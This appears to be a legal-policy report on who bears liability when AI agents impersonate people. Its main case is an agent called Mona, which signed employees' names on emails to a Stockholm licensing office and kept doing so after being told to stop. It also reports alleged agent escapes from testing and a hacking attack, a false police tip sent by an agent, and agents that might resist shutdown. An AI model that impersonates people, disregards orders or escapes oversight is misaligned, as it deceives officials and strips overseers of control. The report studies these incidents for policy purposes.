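California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' attack in July on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that hundreds of agents escaped from a test environment and then carried out the attack over about two and a half days. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of the escape in the preceding weeks, and that it has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

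These are allegations, and no one has reported a ruling on them. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, told Boone that the suit seemed to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

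Bonta's argument about foreseeability would help a claimant in Mona's case. He argues that some such incident was predictable because OpenAI knew its models often take deceptive and destructive actions to complete their tasks, not that OpenAI should have predicted this particular attack. A claimant could likewise argue that Google did not have to foresee an email to a Stockholm licensing office if it knew that its models sometimes deceived people to get a job done. Pusateri's reply might support this argument, because Google should know about a problem that every major lab has identified. But he was speaking in November, and the claimant would have to prove what Google knew in the spring.

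In other respects, the claim is harder to apply to the Stockholm case. OpenAI both developed and ran the models, so it chose the task, built the test environment and was responsible for monitoring. In Stockholm, Andon Labs did the equivalent work. The complaint also distinguishes between OpenAI's public models and its experimental ones, from which the company had allegedly removed safeguards. Andon Labs is not known to have used an experimental version of Gemini.

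Bonta is suing under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not for negligence or a defective product. A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as safety. The state can ask a court to stop a public nuisance without proving that a particular person lost money, which would avoid the main problem with the claims over Mona's emails. But two emails to one office are very unlikely to amount to a public nuisance.

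A developer could face such a claim even if other companies were running its model. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Co.* (2017), a California appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous, even though other people had applied it. Making and selling the paint alone would not have made them liable. If thousands of businesses used one model to write to regulators and it routinely signed false names, California would have a similar argument against a developer that had promoted the model for this work while knowing that it did this.

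## Whether existing liability deters impersonation

Liability can prevent impersonation only if the threat of a lawsuit, a fine or a lost licence persuades someone to take precautions before an AI agent writes to an official. Economists usually assume that a business compares the cost of a precaution with the penalties it expects to avoid. On that assumption, existing law gives many operators little reason to check their agents' emails, mainly because nobody is likely to notice a false name. Operators with a valuable licence to lose have much more reason to check.

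### The operator's calculation

An operator that cares only about money takes a precaution when

c < n × p × S

Here c is the cost of the precaution, n is the number of impersonations it prevents, p is the chance that someone would discover any one of them, and S is the operator's loss from each discovery. S includes damages, fines, legal fees, lost business and trouble with the regulator.

In an example with invented figures, an agent sends 1,000 emails a year and signs a false name on 20 of them. Paying someone $3 to check each email costs $3,000, and the checker catches 19 of the 20. If each false name has a 5% chance of being discovered and each discovery costs the operator $500, checking saves the operator 19 × 0.05 × $500 = $475 on average. Checking would leave the operator $2,525 worse off, so it doesn't check.

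Checking pays only if each discovery costs the operator more than $3,000 ÷ (19 × p), which depends heavily on the chance of discovery:

| Chance of discovery | Checking pays if each discovery costs more than about |
|---|---|
| 5% | $3,158 |
| 10% | $1,579 |
| 50% | $316 |
| 100% | $158 |

An impersonation does the same harm whether or not anyone finds out who wrote the email. Preventing 19 impersonations for $3,000 costs about $158 each, so checking is worthwhile for society if the average impersonation does more harm than that. A false name on a request for an update probably does much less. But if one impersonation in 200 led to $50,000 of harm, for example because an unsuitable bar got a licence, the average would be $250 even if the other 199 were harmless. The operator in the example still wouldn't check, even though checking would then prevent $4,750 of harm for $3,000.

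*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) gives the standard rule that a penalty should equal the harm divided by the probability of detection. In this formula, doubling the chance of detection has the same effect as doubling the penalty. In principle, a government could therefore save money by catching very few offenders and punishing them severely, an idea associated with the economist Gary Becker.

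Arlen and Kraakman explain why large penalties often fail to make up for a low chance of detection. Offenders may be unable to pay, and a harsh punishment for a minor wrong seems unjust. Innocent people may plead guilty to avoid risking a very large penalty. There is also evidence that people respond more to a high chance of a small fine than to a low chance of a large one, even when the average cost is the same. A court is unlikely to fine a café $100,000 because its software signed a colleague's name on a request for an update, so better detection may be the only practical way to make checking worthwhile.

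The example also assumes that the operator checks all its mail. If all 19 impersonations were in 100 emails to public authorities, checking only those emails would cost $300 and save $475. Both of Mona's reported impersonations were in emails to one office, so a selective check would have been sensible.

An operator can make this calculation only if it knows its agent might impersonate someone. One that has never seen its agent do so may assume that n is zero, in which case a larger penalty would not change its decision. Liability therefore had a better chance of preventing Mona's second impersonation than its first. Nobody has published reliable figures on how often agents write to authorities under employees' names, or how often officials notice, so even a careful operator would have to guess n and p.

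### The effect of penalties on software

Kolt (2026) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that the usual ways of controlling human agents, such as incentives, monitoring and enforcement, may work poorly on AI agents.

Like Desai and Riedl, Kolt doubts that financial incentives can influence software. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who write that robots "will maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize." A developer could try to make an agent value its own money, but the agent's interests might then conflict with its user's, which is the problem agency law tries to solve. An agent that valued its own freedom might resist being switched off.

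Kolt adds that human agents often do harm because they are disloyal, whereas AI agents often do so because they are incompetent. Mona's emails don't fit either description well, because Mona was competent enough to write to the office and was pursuing the operator's goal, but nothing reliably limited its methods. A penalty on the operator could still help, because the operator can change the agent's instructions, email system or underlying model.

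Dalley's *A Theory of Agency Law* supports holding the operator liable. It argues that people who choose to do business through an agent should bear the foreseeable consequences, since they also receive the benefits. Dalley is writing about human agents, but she compares agency to a technology that lets people do more than they could alone, so her reasoning extends easily to software. It also explains why making an agent more loyal to its user is not enough. Kolt warns that an agent that serves one user faithfully may harm everyone else. An operator that profits from faster replies may be happy with an agent that impersonates its staff.

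Kolt argues that monitoring is difficult because AI agents can work at great speed and scale, take unexpected actions and make decisions that are hard to evaluate. Close human supervision also reduces the savings that made the agent attractive. These problems are serious for an agent that manages a large online shop, but less serious for one that writes a café's letters to officials, because there are few letters and the checker can start by looking at the name at the bottom of each.

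Kolt also discusses using AI agents to monitor other AI agents, but warns that the monitors could fail in similar ways and that people might trust them too much. Even an unreliable monitor could be worth buying if it were cheap. In the example, an automated check at 10 cents an email would cost $100. If it prevented only 10 of the 20 impersonations, it would save the operator 10 × 0.05 × $500 = $250. Weak liability can therefore persuade an operator to adopt a cheap precaution, but not an expensive one.

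Prison and disgrace have no obvious effect on software. Switching an agent off is effective, but Kolt points out that this may be very costly when the agent does important work, and that some agents may be able to resist. Neither problem seems likely to stop a café from revoking an agent's email account.

Kolt acknowledges Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira's counterargument that companies producing AI systems may care a great deal about their reputations and could train agents to take reputational harm into account. Kolt's analysis is therefore a good argument against trying to deter Mona directly, but a much weaker one against penalizing the companies that build and run such agents.

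### Operators that cannot pay

An operator that responds rationally to penalties will still ignore any amount beyond what it can pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 in assets, who treats a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one. Such people may take too little care and engage in too much risky activity.

Suppose the operator in the earlier example has only $4,000. If each impersonation has a 5% chance of discovery, the chance that at least one of the 19 is discovered is 1 − 0.95^19, or about 62%. Even if one discovery cost the operator all $4,000, its average loss would be about $2,490. That is less than the $3,000 cost of checking, so no penalty, however large, would make checking the cheaper choice. If the chance of discovery rose to 50%, at least one discovery would be almost certain and the average loss could approach $4,000,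 so a large enough penalty would make checking cheaper.

Mona's café was nearly out of money by June, although its operator may have had more. A larger business could also run each agent through a separate company with few assets, leaving little for a successful claimant to collect.

Shavell finds that this problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. For example, a $1,000 precaution might halve a 10% risk of causing $100,000 in harm. It is worth taking because it prevents $5,000 of harm on average. But if the business has only $15,000, the precaution reduces its expected loss under strict liability from $1,500 to $750, which is less than the precaution costs. Under negligence, a business that takes proper care owes nothing, so the precaution saves it $1,500.

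This is one advantage of the present law, under which a claimant usually has to prove that Mona's operator was careless. But Lior still objects that a negligence rule does little to limit how much a careful operator uses its agent.

Insurance could pay victims when the operator can't, but Shavell explains why a business with few assets may not want it. If the person with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium pays for losses they would never have borne themselves. Insurance can encourage a precaution if the insurer is able to verify it and charges less to customers who take it. Otherwise, insured customers may have less reason to be careful. An insurer could easily confirm that an email system adds a fixed signature naming the AI agent, but it would find it harder to tell whether an employee reads each draft attentively or just clicks "approve".

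Governments sometimes require insurance or a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005) argues in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that such rules may improve decisions about risky activities but can also exclude people with little money from worthwhile ones. That exclusion would be hard to justify if the rules only prevented a few misleading emails from small cafés, but it is perhaps reasonable for agents that file fire safety reports.

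### Losses too small to sue over

An operator able to pay may still face no claim. Mona took up the time of many people, including officials. According to the company's account, as quoted by Willison, Mona often sent suppliers several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY" when it needed to cancel or change an order. If an agent wasted 15 minutes for each of 200 people whose time was worth $40 an hour, the total loss would be $2,000, but each person would have lost only $10. No one would hire a lawyer over $10, and courts would often refuse to compensate such a loss.

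*Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, 2005) distinguishes an injurer's inability to pay from a victim's reluctance to sue. Inability to pay caps liability, while reluctance to sue reduces it proportionally. If only one victim in ten sues, a court could in theory restore the deterrent by awarding ten times the loss. But a larger award would have no effect on a business that had already lost everything. The paper also disputes the view in earlier research that both problems are generally milder under negligence, so Shavell's result may not apply to every kind of precaution.

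Multiplying damages doesn't deter impersonation if nobody sues. A public authority could instead act against many small wrongs together, as New York's attorney general did over the faked net neutrality comments, but that case involved millions of messages. A prosecutor with limited staff has little reason to spend weeks on two emails from a café, and an operator can predict this.

The employees whose names Mona used have more at stake individually than most of the people it contacted, but complaining is hard for them because the likely defendant is their employer. An employee may reasonably be willing to have an awkward conversation with the boss to correct the record, but not to sue. In that case, the operator learns about the problem without paying damages.

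### Discouraging companies from looking

Heavy penalties can also make a company less willing to look for misconduct. Arlen and Kraakman call this a perverse effect of holding companies strictly liable for their employees' wrongs. Monitoring deters some misconduct, but it also produces evidence the government can use to punish the company for the misconduct that still occurs.

In their example, if the company doesn't monitor its employees, five break the law and the government detects one violation in five, so the company expects to pay one penalty. If it does monitor them, only three break the law, but the government detects half of the violations, so the company expects to pay 1.5 penalties plus the cost of monitoring. Raising the penalty discourages monitoring further, because monitoring adds $500 to the company's expected penalties at $1,000 per violation and $5,000 at $10,000 per violation.

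A rule that excuses companies that monitor properly avoids this problem. If the penalty is twice the cost of monitoring and the other figures stay the same, a company that monitors pays only for the monitoring, while one that doesn't can expect to pay twice as much in penalties. But a court has to decide what proper monitoring is, and companies will do too little if it sets the standard too low or waste money if it sets it too high.

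Arlen and Kraakman still prefer strict liability for most precautions that don't affect the chance of detection, because a company usually knows better than a court which ones will work. This distinction applies well to AI agents. A fixed signature stops an agent from impersonating an employee but doesn't reveal earlier impersonations to investigators, so strict liability would encourage operators to use one. Searching an agent's old emails for false names and reporting any to the office makes a penalty more likely, so an operator would be more willing to do this if it reduced the penalty. Arlen and Kraakman therefore favour combining both approaches, with high penalties that are reduced but not eliminated for companies that monitor and report misconduct.

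Their analysis needs some adjustment for software, because monitoring could be more or less useful than in the original example, depending on how the operator responds. Employees behave better when they think someone may be watching, but searching Mona's sent mail would prevent nothing unless someone acted on the results. An operator that found a false name and didn't effectively address it would only have created evidence against itself. But one change to the email system could prevent every later false signature, which a warning to one employee can't do.

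The public knows about Mona's emails only because Andon Labs described them. The company says the café is not a commercial venture, according to PYMNTS, and a startling failure is useful for its research. An ordinary café owner who found the same emails would have a good reason to delete them and say nothing.

Andon Labs revealed the impersonation in its own account, before outside attention had exposed it. The account appeared five days after the OECD incident monitor's entry on the café, dated 29 April, which stated that no direct harm had yet occurred. If the law had imposed a large automatic penalty for every false signature, the company might have left the episode out, and other operators would have lost a useful warning.

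Good records could make liability much more effective. Kolt notes that developers can design AI agents to record their activities automatically and in detail. In the earlier example, the operator expects about one of the 19 impersonations to be discovered. If any single discovery led an investigator to the agent's records, and these revealed the other 18, the expected number of discoveries would rise to about 12. At $500 each, the expected cost would be about $5,900, so paying $3,000 to check the emails would be worthwhile. But this higher expected cost also gives a dishonest operator a reason not to keep records.

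### The case that existing law is enough

Herbosch, who thinks tort law needs only limited changes, is concerned partly that liability could discourage useful technology if companies had to bear all the costs of AI systems that also bring large benefits to others. This is a good reason for caution about imposing liability for medical AI. The concern matters less for an agent that impersonates staff, because the operator gets most of the benefit of a faster reply.

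Herbosch also contrasts a driver who chooses to use an autonomous vehicle with a patient who doesn't know that a hospital is using AI. A licensing official who receives an email like Mona's is in the patient's position. The official can't refuse to deal with the software, or ask for extra proof because of it, without knowing it is there. Pressure from the person affected is therefore a poor substitute for liability here.

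The risk of losing approvals is a better argument for leaving the law alone. This risk doesn't depend on finding a victim with a large loss, and it can deter an operator that has little cash but valuable future business. Suppose an alcohol licence will bring a bar $60,000 in profit over several years, and the bar has a 10% chance of losing the licence if a false signature is discovered. This adds $6,000 to the expected cost of a discovery. The bar should pay for the $3 checks even if the chance of discovery is only 5%.

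Swedish municipalities do revoke licences. Kungjort's *Serveringstillståndet för Nivå dras in* (2026) reports that Haninge, south of Stockholm, withdrew Haninge Kolgrill AB's licence. Officials could not establish who owned and financed the business, the company did not meet the requirement to know the alcohol rules, and inspectors had repeatedly found breaches. These failings were far more serious than a false name on a request for an update, so the decision is weak evidence that the café would have lost a licence over Mona's emails alone.

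An operator may also behave well because it will need the regulator's goodwill again. A café depends on officials for several permits and for later inspections, and an official who has caught it in a lie may examine its next application more closely. A few weeks' delay in opening an outdoor terrace could cost more than any likely fine. But an operator that needs only one permit, or expects to close soon, has much less reason to protect the relationship. Arlen and Kraakman make a similar point about a company's reputation among its own employees. They think this reputation influences the company most when others can quickly observe its conduct and the relationship is likely to continue.

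Reputation with the public is a less dependable deterrent. A café's customers have little reason to care who signed a letter to the city, though they may stay away if the café poisons someone. A large AI developer has more to lose, because businesses may hesitate to give its model access to their email if the model is known for impersonating staff. But those businesses first have to hear about the impersonation, and their suppliers and competitors may have no reason to report it.

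People also obey laws for reasons other than cost. Arlen and Kornhauser argue in *Deterring Corporate Crime* that laws deter misconduct partly by setting social and ethical norms, and that corporate liability is vital to this effect. Someone told Mona to stop impersonating employees, although no one is reported to have threatened the company with a penalty. This suggests that the person thought the behaviour was wrong, or at least embarrassing, but that belief did not lead to an effective safeguard.

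Existing law probably gives an established restaurant group enough reason to check the letters its AI agents send to the licensing office. The group has valuable licences, expects to deal with the same officials for years and can afford a reviewer. A new business with little money and no licence to lose has much less reason to check, particularly if it expects no one to ask the employee named in a letter whether they wrote it.

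## Proposed duties for operators and developers

A duty that applies before anyone suffers a loss could give even a new café with little money a reason to check its agent's letters. Lawmakers and practitioners have proposed such duties for operators, the authorities that receive the letters, and developers. As of early December 2026, most were still drafts or recommendations. The main exceptions were an EU disclosure rule, which began to apply three months after Andon Labs described Mona's emails, and a US rule against posing as a business.

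### Disclosure that an AI is writing

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to prohibiting what Mona did. Since 2 August 2026, providers of AI systems meant to interact directly with people must design them so that those people are told clearly, no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. The exception is when this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person.

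The article probably covers emails to officials, because an official is a person and it does not exempt messages to public authorities. An operator could argue that it built its agent to run a café, not to interact with people, but Mona's work included hiring staff and writing to suppliers. Mona's emails were also meant to get a reply, so the argument is weaker for them than for a form that a program submits to a website and that nobody answers.

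The Act defines the provider as the company that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name, even for its own use. Andon Labs built Mona on Gemini, so it would probably be Mona's provider as well as its operator. A café owner who subscribes to a ready-made agent would normally be only a deployer, and the duty would fall on the vendor. The duty would then not cover an owner who deletes the vendor's notice.

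Other parts of Article 50 would help less. Providers must mark AI-generated text in a format that software can detect, and systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. An official reading an ordinary email would not see the mark, and a few lines of text leave little room for one. Deployers must label AI-written text only if they publish it to inform the public about matters of public interest, so this duty does not cover a private email to an office.

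A breach of Article 50 can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For small companies the limit is the lower of the two, so a café with a turnover of €500,000 would risk at most €15,000. In the earlier deterrence example, a fine near that limit would make checking every email worthwhile even with a 5% chance of discovery, but a regulator would be unlikely to impose one that large over two emails.

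If the duty had applied in the spring, its effect would have depended on how Andon Labs complied. A fixed AI notice on every message would have exposed the impersonation immediately. Instructing Mona to disclose that it was an AI would have been a much weaker safeguard, since Mona had already disregarded an order about names.

Disclosure also puts honest operators at a disadvantage if officials answer humans faster, as Mona reportedly expected. A café that labels its mail as AI-written would then wait longer than one that doesn't. Licensing offices could remove most of this disadvantage by answering routine questions in the order they arrive.

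American disclosure laws tend to be narrower. Since 2019, California has prohibited undisclosed bots, but only when someone uses one to mislead a person in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. The ban therefore does not cover an email asking when a licence will be ready.

### Human approval before sending

Willison wants Andon Labs' staff to approve any outgoing action that affects other people. His examples are suppliers who had to correct Mona's mistakes and police officers who had to deal with its sketch. He compares these to an earlier experiment in which an AI agent sent the programmer Rob Pike an unsolicited thank-you email. He does not discuss the impersonation, but his rule would cover false messages as well as honest ones that waste people's time.

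This is a recommendation, and no known law requires a café to follow it. The AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, but that duty will not apply to most of them until 2 December 2027. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes selecting job applicants, so Mona's role in hiring might have brought it within the rules. Even then, the oversight must address risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a company could comply without reading every letter to a licensing office.

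Requiring a person to approve each draft would have prevented both emails if the reviewer had noticed the name. The usual objection is that reviewers stop paying attention. Someone who has approved 300 harmless drafts may well approve the next one without reading to the end. A more reliable rule would require approval from the person whose name appears on the draft. That employee would recognize a letter they had not asked for, whereas a colleague might assume the employee had requested it.

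Waiting for a reviewer's approval also causes delays. If a bakery accepts cancellations only until noon and the reviewer is at lunch, the café pays for bread it does not need. Willison's rule would require approval for the cancellation email because it affects the bakery. A narrower rule covering only letters to public authorities would avoid most such losses, because licensing decisions take weeks and a few hours' delay rarely matters. But it would leave suppliers exposed to "EMERGENCY" emails, the sort of problem that concerned Willison.

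### Records that identify a responsible person

Another proposal would require operators to keep a record linking each filing to a person accountable for it. The record could include the message, the account that sent it, the agent's instructions at the time, and the name of whoever approved the message or supervised the agent.

The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill, includes part of this proposal. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* explains that Senator Mark Warner introduced it in 2026 to govern consumer-facing agents, such as one that shops for its user. The bill would require these agents to keep records of their actions and act only within a documented, limited authorization that the user could revoke. Congress has not passed it. The bill would probably not have covered Mona's emails, because Mona was running a business rather than serving a consumer.

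In the EU, deployers of high-risk systems will have to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but the emails alone would not make Mona a high-risk system.

Records would have helped the two employees prove that they had not written the emails, though they would not have stopped Mona. Records can only help in this way if the responsible person's name comes from a login or some other act by that person. An agent that signs a colleague's name on an email can also type that name into a form.

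The rule could also produce a scapegoat. The automation researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame for a system they barely control. A café could name a part-time barista as the responsible person for 500 filings a month. To prevent this, the rule should require that the person has agreed to the role and can read the agent's messages and switch off its access. In a small company, the responsible person will usually be a director.

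### Reporting unauthorized acts

On 9 October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents involving their models and repair any harm (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). Cross lists its demands, which the task force called "not optional": companies must immediately disclose unauthorized behaviour by agents, offer a remedy to those affected and cooperate with law enforcement.

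Neither Cross nor Stanciuc identifies a statute behind the demand or a penalty for ignoring it. The demand seems to be political pressure rather than law, although large developers have good reasons to comply with an administration that regulates and buys their products. It followed Anthropic's disclosure of the visa forms and other incidents. It addresses AI companies, so a café that merely uses an agent would probably not think it applied.

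One of those other incidents shows why the timing of a report matters. Cross writes that on 18 July an Anthropic agent submitted a false homicide tip through the Philadelphia police's online hotline. Anthropic's public report appeared almost twelve weeks later. Detectives could have wasted a lot of time by then if they had believed the tip. But a rule that requires a report within, say, three days of discovery depends on the company's efforts to find incidents. Anthropic found these through an internal audit, and a company that never audits its agents would have nothing to report.

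A duty to tell the recipient would have been useful in Stockholm. Andon Labs published its account of the impersonation, but no one has reported that it told the licensing office, and Swedish officials can't be expected to follow an American start-up's blog. If the operator had been required to correct the first email within a day or two, the office would have known about the false name. It might then have questioned a second employee's name if the correction had arrived before Mona used it.

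The duty to report needs a threshold, because reporting every mistake would waste more of the office's time than the mistakes themselves. It is reasonable to require reports of false identities, false statements that could affect a decision, and filings that nobody authorized, but not of a typing error in a street name. Honest reporting should also reduce the penalty, for the reasons Arlen and Kraakman give. Otherwise, operators will have a reason not to look for violations.

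Congress may eventually make some reporting compulsory. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill, would require companies that develop the most advanced ("frontier") models to report incidents (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). That requirement could apply to Google, but Google could report an incident only after learning what its customer's agent had written to a licensing office.

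### Electronic identity and authentication standards

A licensing office could instead refuse to act on a message until it has verified the sender. In Sweden, the obvious tool is BankID, which the police did not require for Mona's outdoor seating application.

If the office had accepted questions and promises only through a service with a BankID login, Mona could not have impersonated anyone unless an employee had lent it a login. A human would have had to log in and submit the message, which would have provided both approval and a record. Requiring BankID only on application forms would not have helped, because Mona used the false names in emails.

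A login requirement would burden some honest applicants. A foreign owner without a Swedish bank account cannot get BankID, and the planned state alternative would not help until it was available to them. An office could let these applicants visit in person or send a certified copy of a passport, but that is slower and more expensive for both sides. Requiring a login to ask about opening hours would be excessive, but it is more reasonable for a message that makes a commitment or changes an application.

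Electronic signatures belong to humans, but EU law also provides electronic seals, which confirm that a document comes from a particular company. With a seal, software could write openly for the company without needing an employee's name. The seal would not show whether a human had read the message, so it would suit a request for an update better than a declaration that a manager is fit to run a bar.

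The AI AGENT Act would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US federal standards agency, to identify technical standards for authentication between AI agents and online platforms. Existing email authentication confirms at most that a message came from a particular domain, so Mona's emails would have passed if they were sent from the company's domain.

A better standard would give the agent its own credential, such as one identifying it as an automated agent of Vectorview AB with permission to ask about one application. The office's system could display the credential next to the message, which would make a mismatch with the signature obvious. The standard would prevent little unless the office also flagged unauthenticated mail, because an agent could otherwise avoid the system by writing from an ordinary mailbox.

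### Basic checks by licensing officers

After the Heaven case, Kolvin advised licensing authorities, in comments published by 11KBW, never to accept representations by encrypted email, to treat the use of AI as a risk factor, and to make a limited check that a message comes from a real person. These measures do not depend on new technology. He thinks a check is fair when there is evidence that a representation is false, when its supposed author may not exist, or when contact details are missing. 11KBW notes that the Metropolitan Police has other similar complaints.

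This is one barrister's advice and does not bind any authority. Kolvin was also discussing objections to a licence, where an official may know nothing about the sender. An email from an applicant's employee seems less suspicious. Mona's emails named real people at a company that was opening a café, and no one has reported that the emails lacked contact details, so Kolvin's conditions for a check might not have been met. Refusing encrypted email would have made no difference if Mona used an ordinary account.

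Treating AI use as a risk factor could catch more cases, but it would inconvenience many honest people. Suppose an office receives 1,000 letters, of which 10 are false. AI wrote nine of the false letters and helped with 40% of the honest ones. If officers can recognize every letter that involved AI, they will check 405 letters to find nine false ones, and about 98% of the people they check will be honest. At five minutes each, the checks would take almost 34 hours.

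Kolvin acknowledges that someone who struggles with the language or the formality of the proceedings may use AI innocently. In Stockholm, that could be a café owner who speaks little Swedish. If AI use alone triggered a check, immigrants might wait longer for a licence because they used AI to write a clear letter. AI use will also become a less informative risk factor as more honest applicants adopt it.

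Officials would have less work if the need for a check depended on what the message would change. An official who only has to give an expected decision date can answer without knowing who is asking. But before relying on a promise that a named employee will supervise the bar, the official should telephone that employee on a number from an official register or an earlier verified document. One such call would have exposed either of Mona's emails, though no one knows whether they contained a promise that would have justified it.

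### Bills that would make developers liable

Several American drafts would use liability to change how companies build or run AI agents. None is law:

| Draft | Who would be liable, and for what | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| CLAIM Act | Developers, for harm their agents cause, even if they took reasonable care | Draft released in October 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Developers, for unintended actions their models take against third parties | Discussion draft released on 2 December 2026 |
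| Hawley–Murphy bill | Operators and developers, for hacking by AI agents | Announced by 1 October 2026 |
| Trump America AI Act | Developers and deployers, for breaching a duty to prevent foreseeable harm | Discussion draft, March 2026 |

Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Stanciuc reports that it would make developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. Someone who lost money because of Mona's emails would then no longer have to show that Google had tested Gemini badly. The Act would still have to cover their loss, and if it covered only injury and property damage, it would not help the employees.

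Strict liability would not necessarily have made Google train Gemini differently. In the earlier example, training to prevent false signatures cost $1 million and the signatures did $500,000 of harm. A developer that paid for all the harm would still save $500,000 by skipping the training, though the victims would receive compensation. If the harm were $5 million, the developer would have a strong reason to pay for the training, but only if enough victims sued.

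*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a more ambitious proposal, the SAFE AI Act, under which government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before deployment. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Testing could reveal that a model tends to impersonate people, although evaluators looking for catastrophic risks may not spend much time on how it handles a café's correspondence.

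The draft's liability rule fits Mona better. Google did not intend Gemini to sign employees' names, and the emails affected an office and two employees who had no contract with Google. A court would have to decide whether a misleading request for an update is an action "against" any of them. Using an employee's name without permission seems closer to such an action than asking an official a question does.

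The word "unintended" could also cause disputes, because the operator usually has the best evidence of what it intended. If a café owner told an agent to use whichever employee's name got the quickest answer, then deleted the instruction and blamed the model, the developer would need the agent's records to defend itself. This is a good reason to combine developer liability with a duty on operators to keep logs.

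Hashim and colleagues report an 18-month delay before most of the draft's measures take effect, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until about July 2028. Democrats are due to take control of Congress in January, but Hashim and Irwin wrote in October that nothing would pass without some Republican votes. The draft has only one Republican backer, Celeste Maloy.

The bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would cover operators as well as developers, but only for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Mona did not hack anything, so the bill would not apply.

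Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act might have had more effect on Andon Labs, which left Mona with an unchecked mailbox. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) explains that the act would impose a duty of care on deployers as well as developers. It addresses Andon Labs more directly than the other three drafts do, but would add less where ordinary negligence law already requires the same care.

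According to The Regulatory Review, Cullen O'Keefe and coauthors propose that agents for high-stakes work be designed to refuse illegal actions, even when those actions would help their principals, and that the law impose duties directly on AI agents without necessarily making them legal persons. An agent that reliably refused to pose as a real person would not have written Mona's emails. But the proposal would require a way to judge an agent's conduct without relying on human intent, because the Swedish offence closest to Mona's conduct requires intent. It would also require a model that follows rules more reliably than Mona followed the order to stop.

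### The Federal Trade Commission's impersonation rule

Since April 2024, a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule has prohibited anyone from materially and falsely posing as a business or one of its officers. The rule counts ordinary employees as officers. The FTC can seek civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation if the defendant knew, or the circumstances fairly implied that it knew, that its conduct was deceptive and prohibited.

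Mona posed as employees of a business, although the FTC wrote the rule mainly for scammers who pretend to work for someone else's company. The larger problem is that the rule requires the false claim to be likely to affect a person's choices or conduct regarding goods or services, and a licensing official who answers an email sooner is not buying anything. The rule would fit the beer wholesaler better if the wholesaler had reserved stock because it trusted the manager whose name was on the email.

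In February 2024 the FTC proposed to prohibit the impersonation of individuals. It also proposed to prohibit companies from supplying goods or services that they know, or have reason to know, a customer will use for unlawful impersonation. It gave an AI platform that generates text, images or video as an example of such a supplier. The FTC is not known to have adopted either change.

The effect on Google would depend on what "reason to know" means. A company with millions of customers can be almost certain that some of them will impersonate someone. If that were enough, the rule could cover every email provider and most model developers. If the company had to know about a particular customer, it would be safe as long as it acted on complaints. This narrower reading is more practical, but it would not have covered Google in the case of Mona's emails, since no one has reported that Google knew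 about either email.

### Lawsuits or new rules

The Trump administration has said it prefers lawsuits to new regulation. Stanciuc quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate." David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, also argues that existing liability law works better than new rules.

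There is a reasonable case for this. Detailed rules written for email agents in 2026 might no longer fit the agents of 2028, whereas a court can apply the standard of reasonable care to whatever a company is using at the time. A developer also knows much more than a regulator about its own model. If it has to pay for the harm, it can choose the cheapest way to prevent it.

The argument assumes that existing law makes somebody liable. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects the policy to lead to conflicts over who pays. According to Stanciuc's summary of her reporting, the main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own, and it is unclear whether the developer or the business using the model should take the blame. Stanciuc also reports that Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University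 of Houston, warns that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that current law might hold nobody liable.

Mona's emails partly support Weil, because no human is known to have had the intent that the closest offences require. His warning is less accurate for other liability, such as a data protection claim or the refusal of a licence. The individual losses in Stockholm were tiny, and Bessent's policy would not solve that problem even if courts settled who was liable, because someone would still have to think a lawsuit was worth bringing.

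The administration has also gone beyond lawsuits with measures that resemble regulation. Its task force demanded incident reports in October, although no known statute supports the demand, and Hashim and colleagues report that it has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Hawley, a Republican, has openly disagreed with the White House. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that he called for new AI regulations at a Senate hearing on 30 September.

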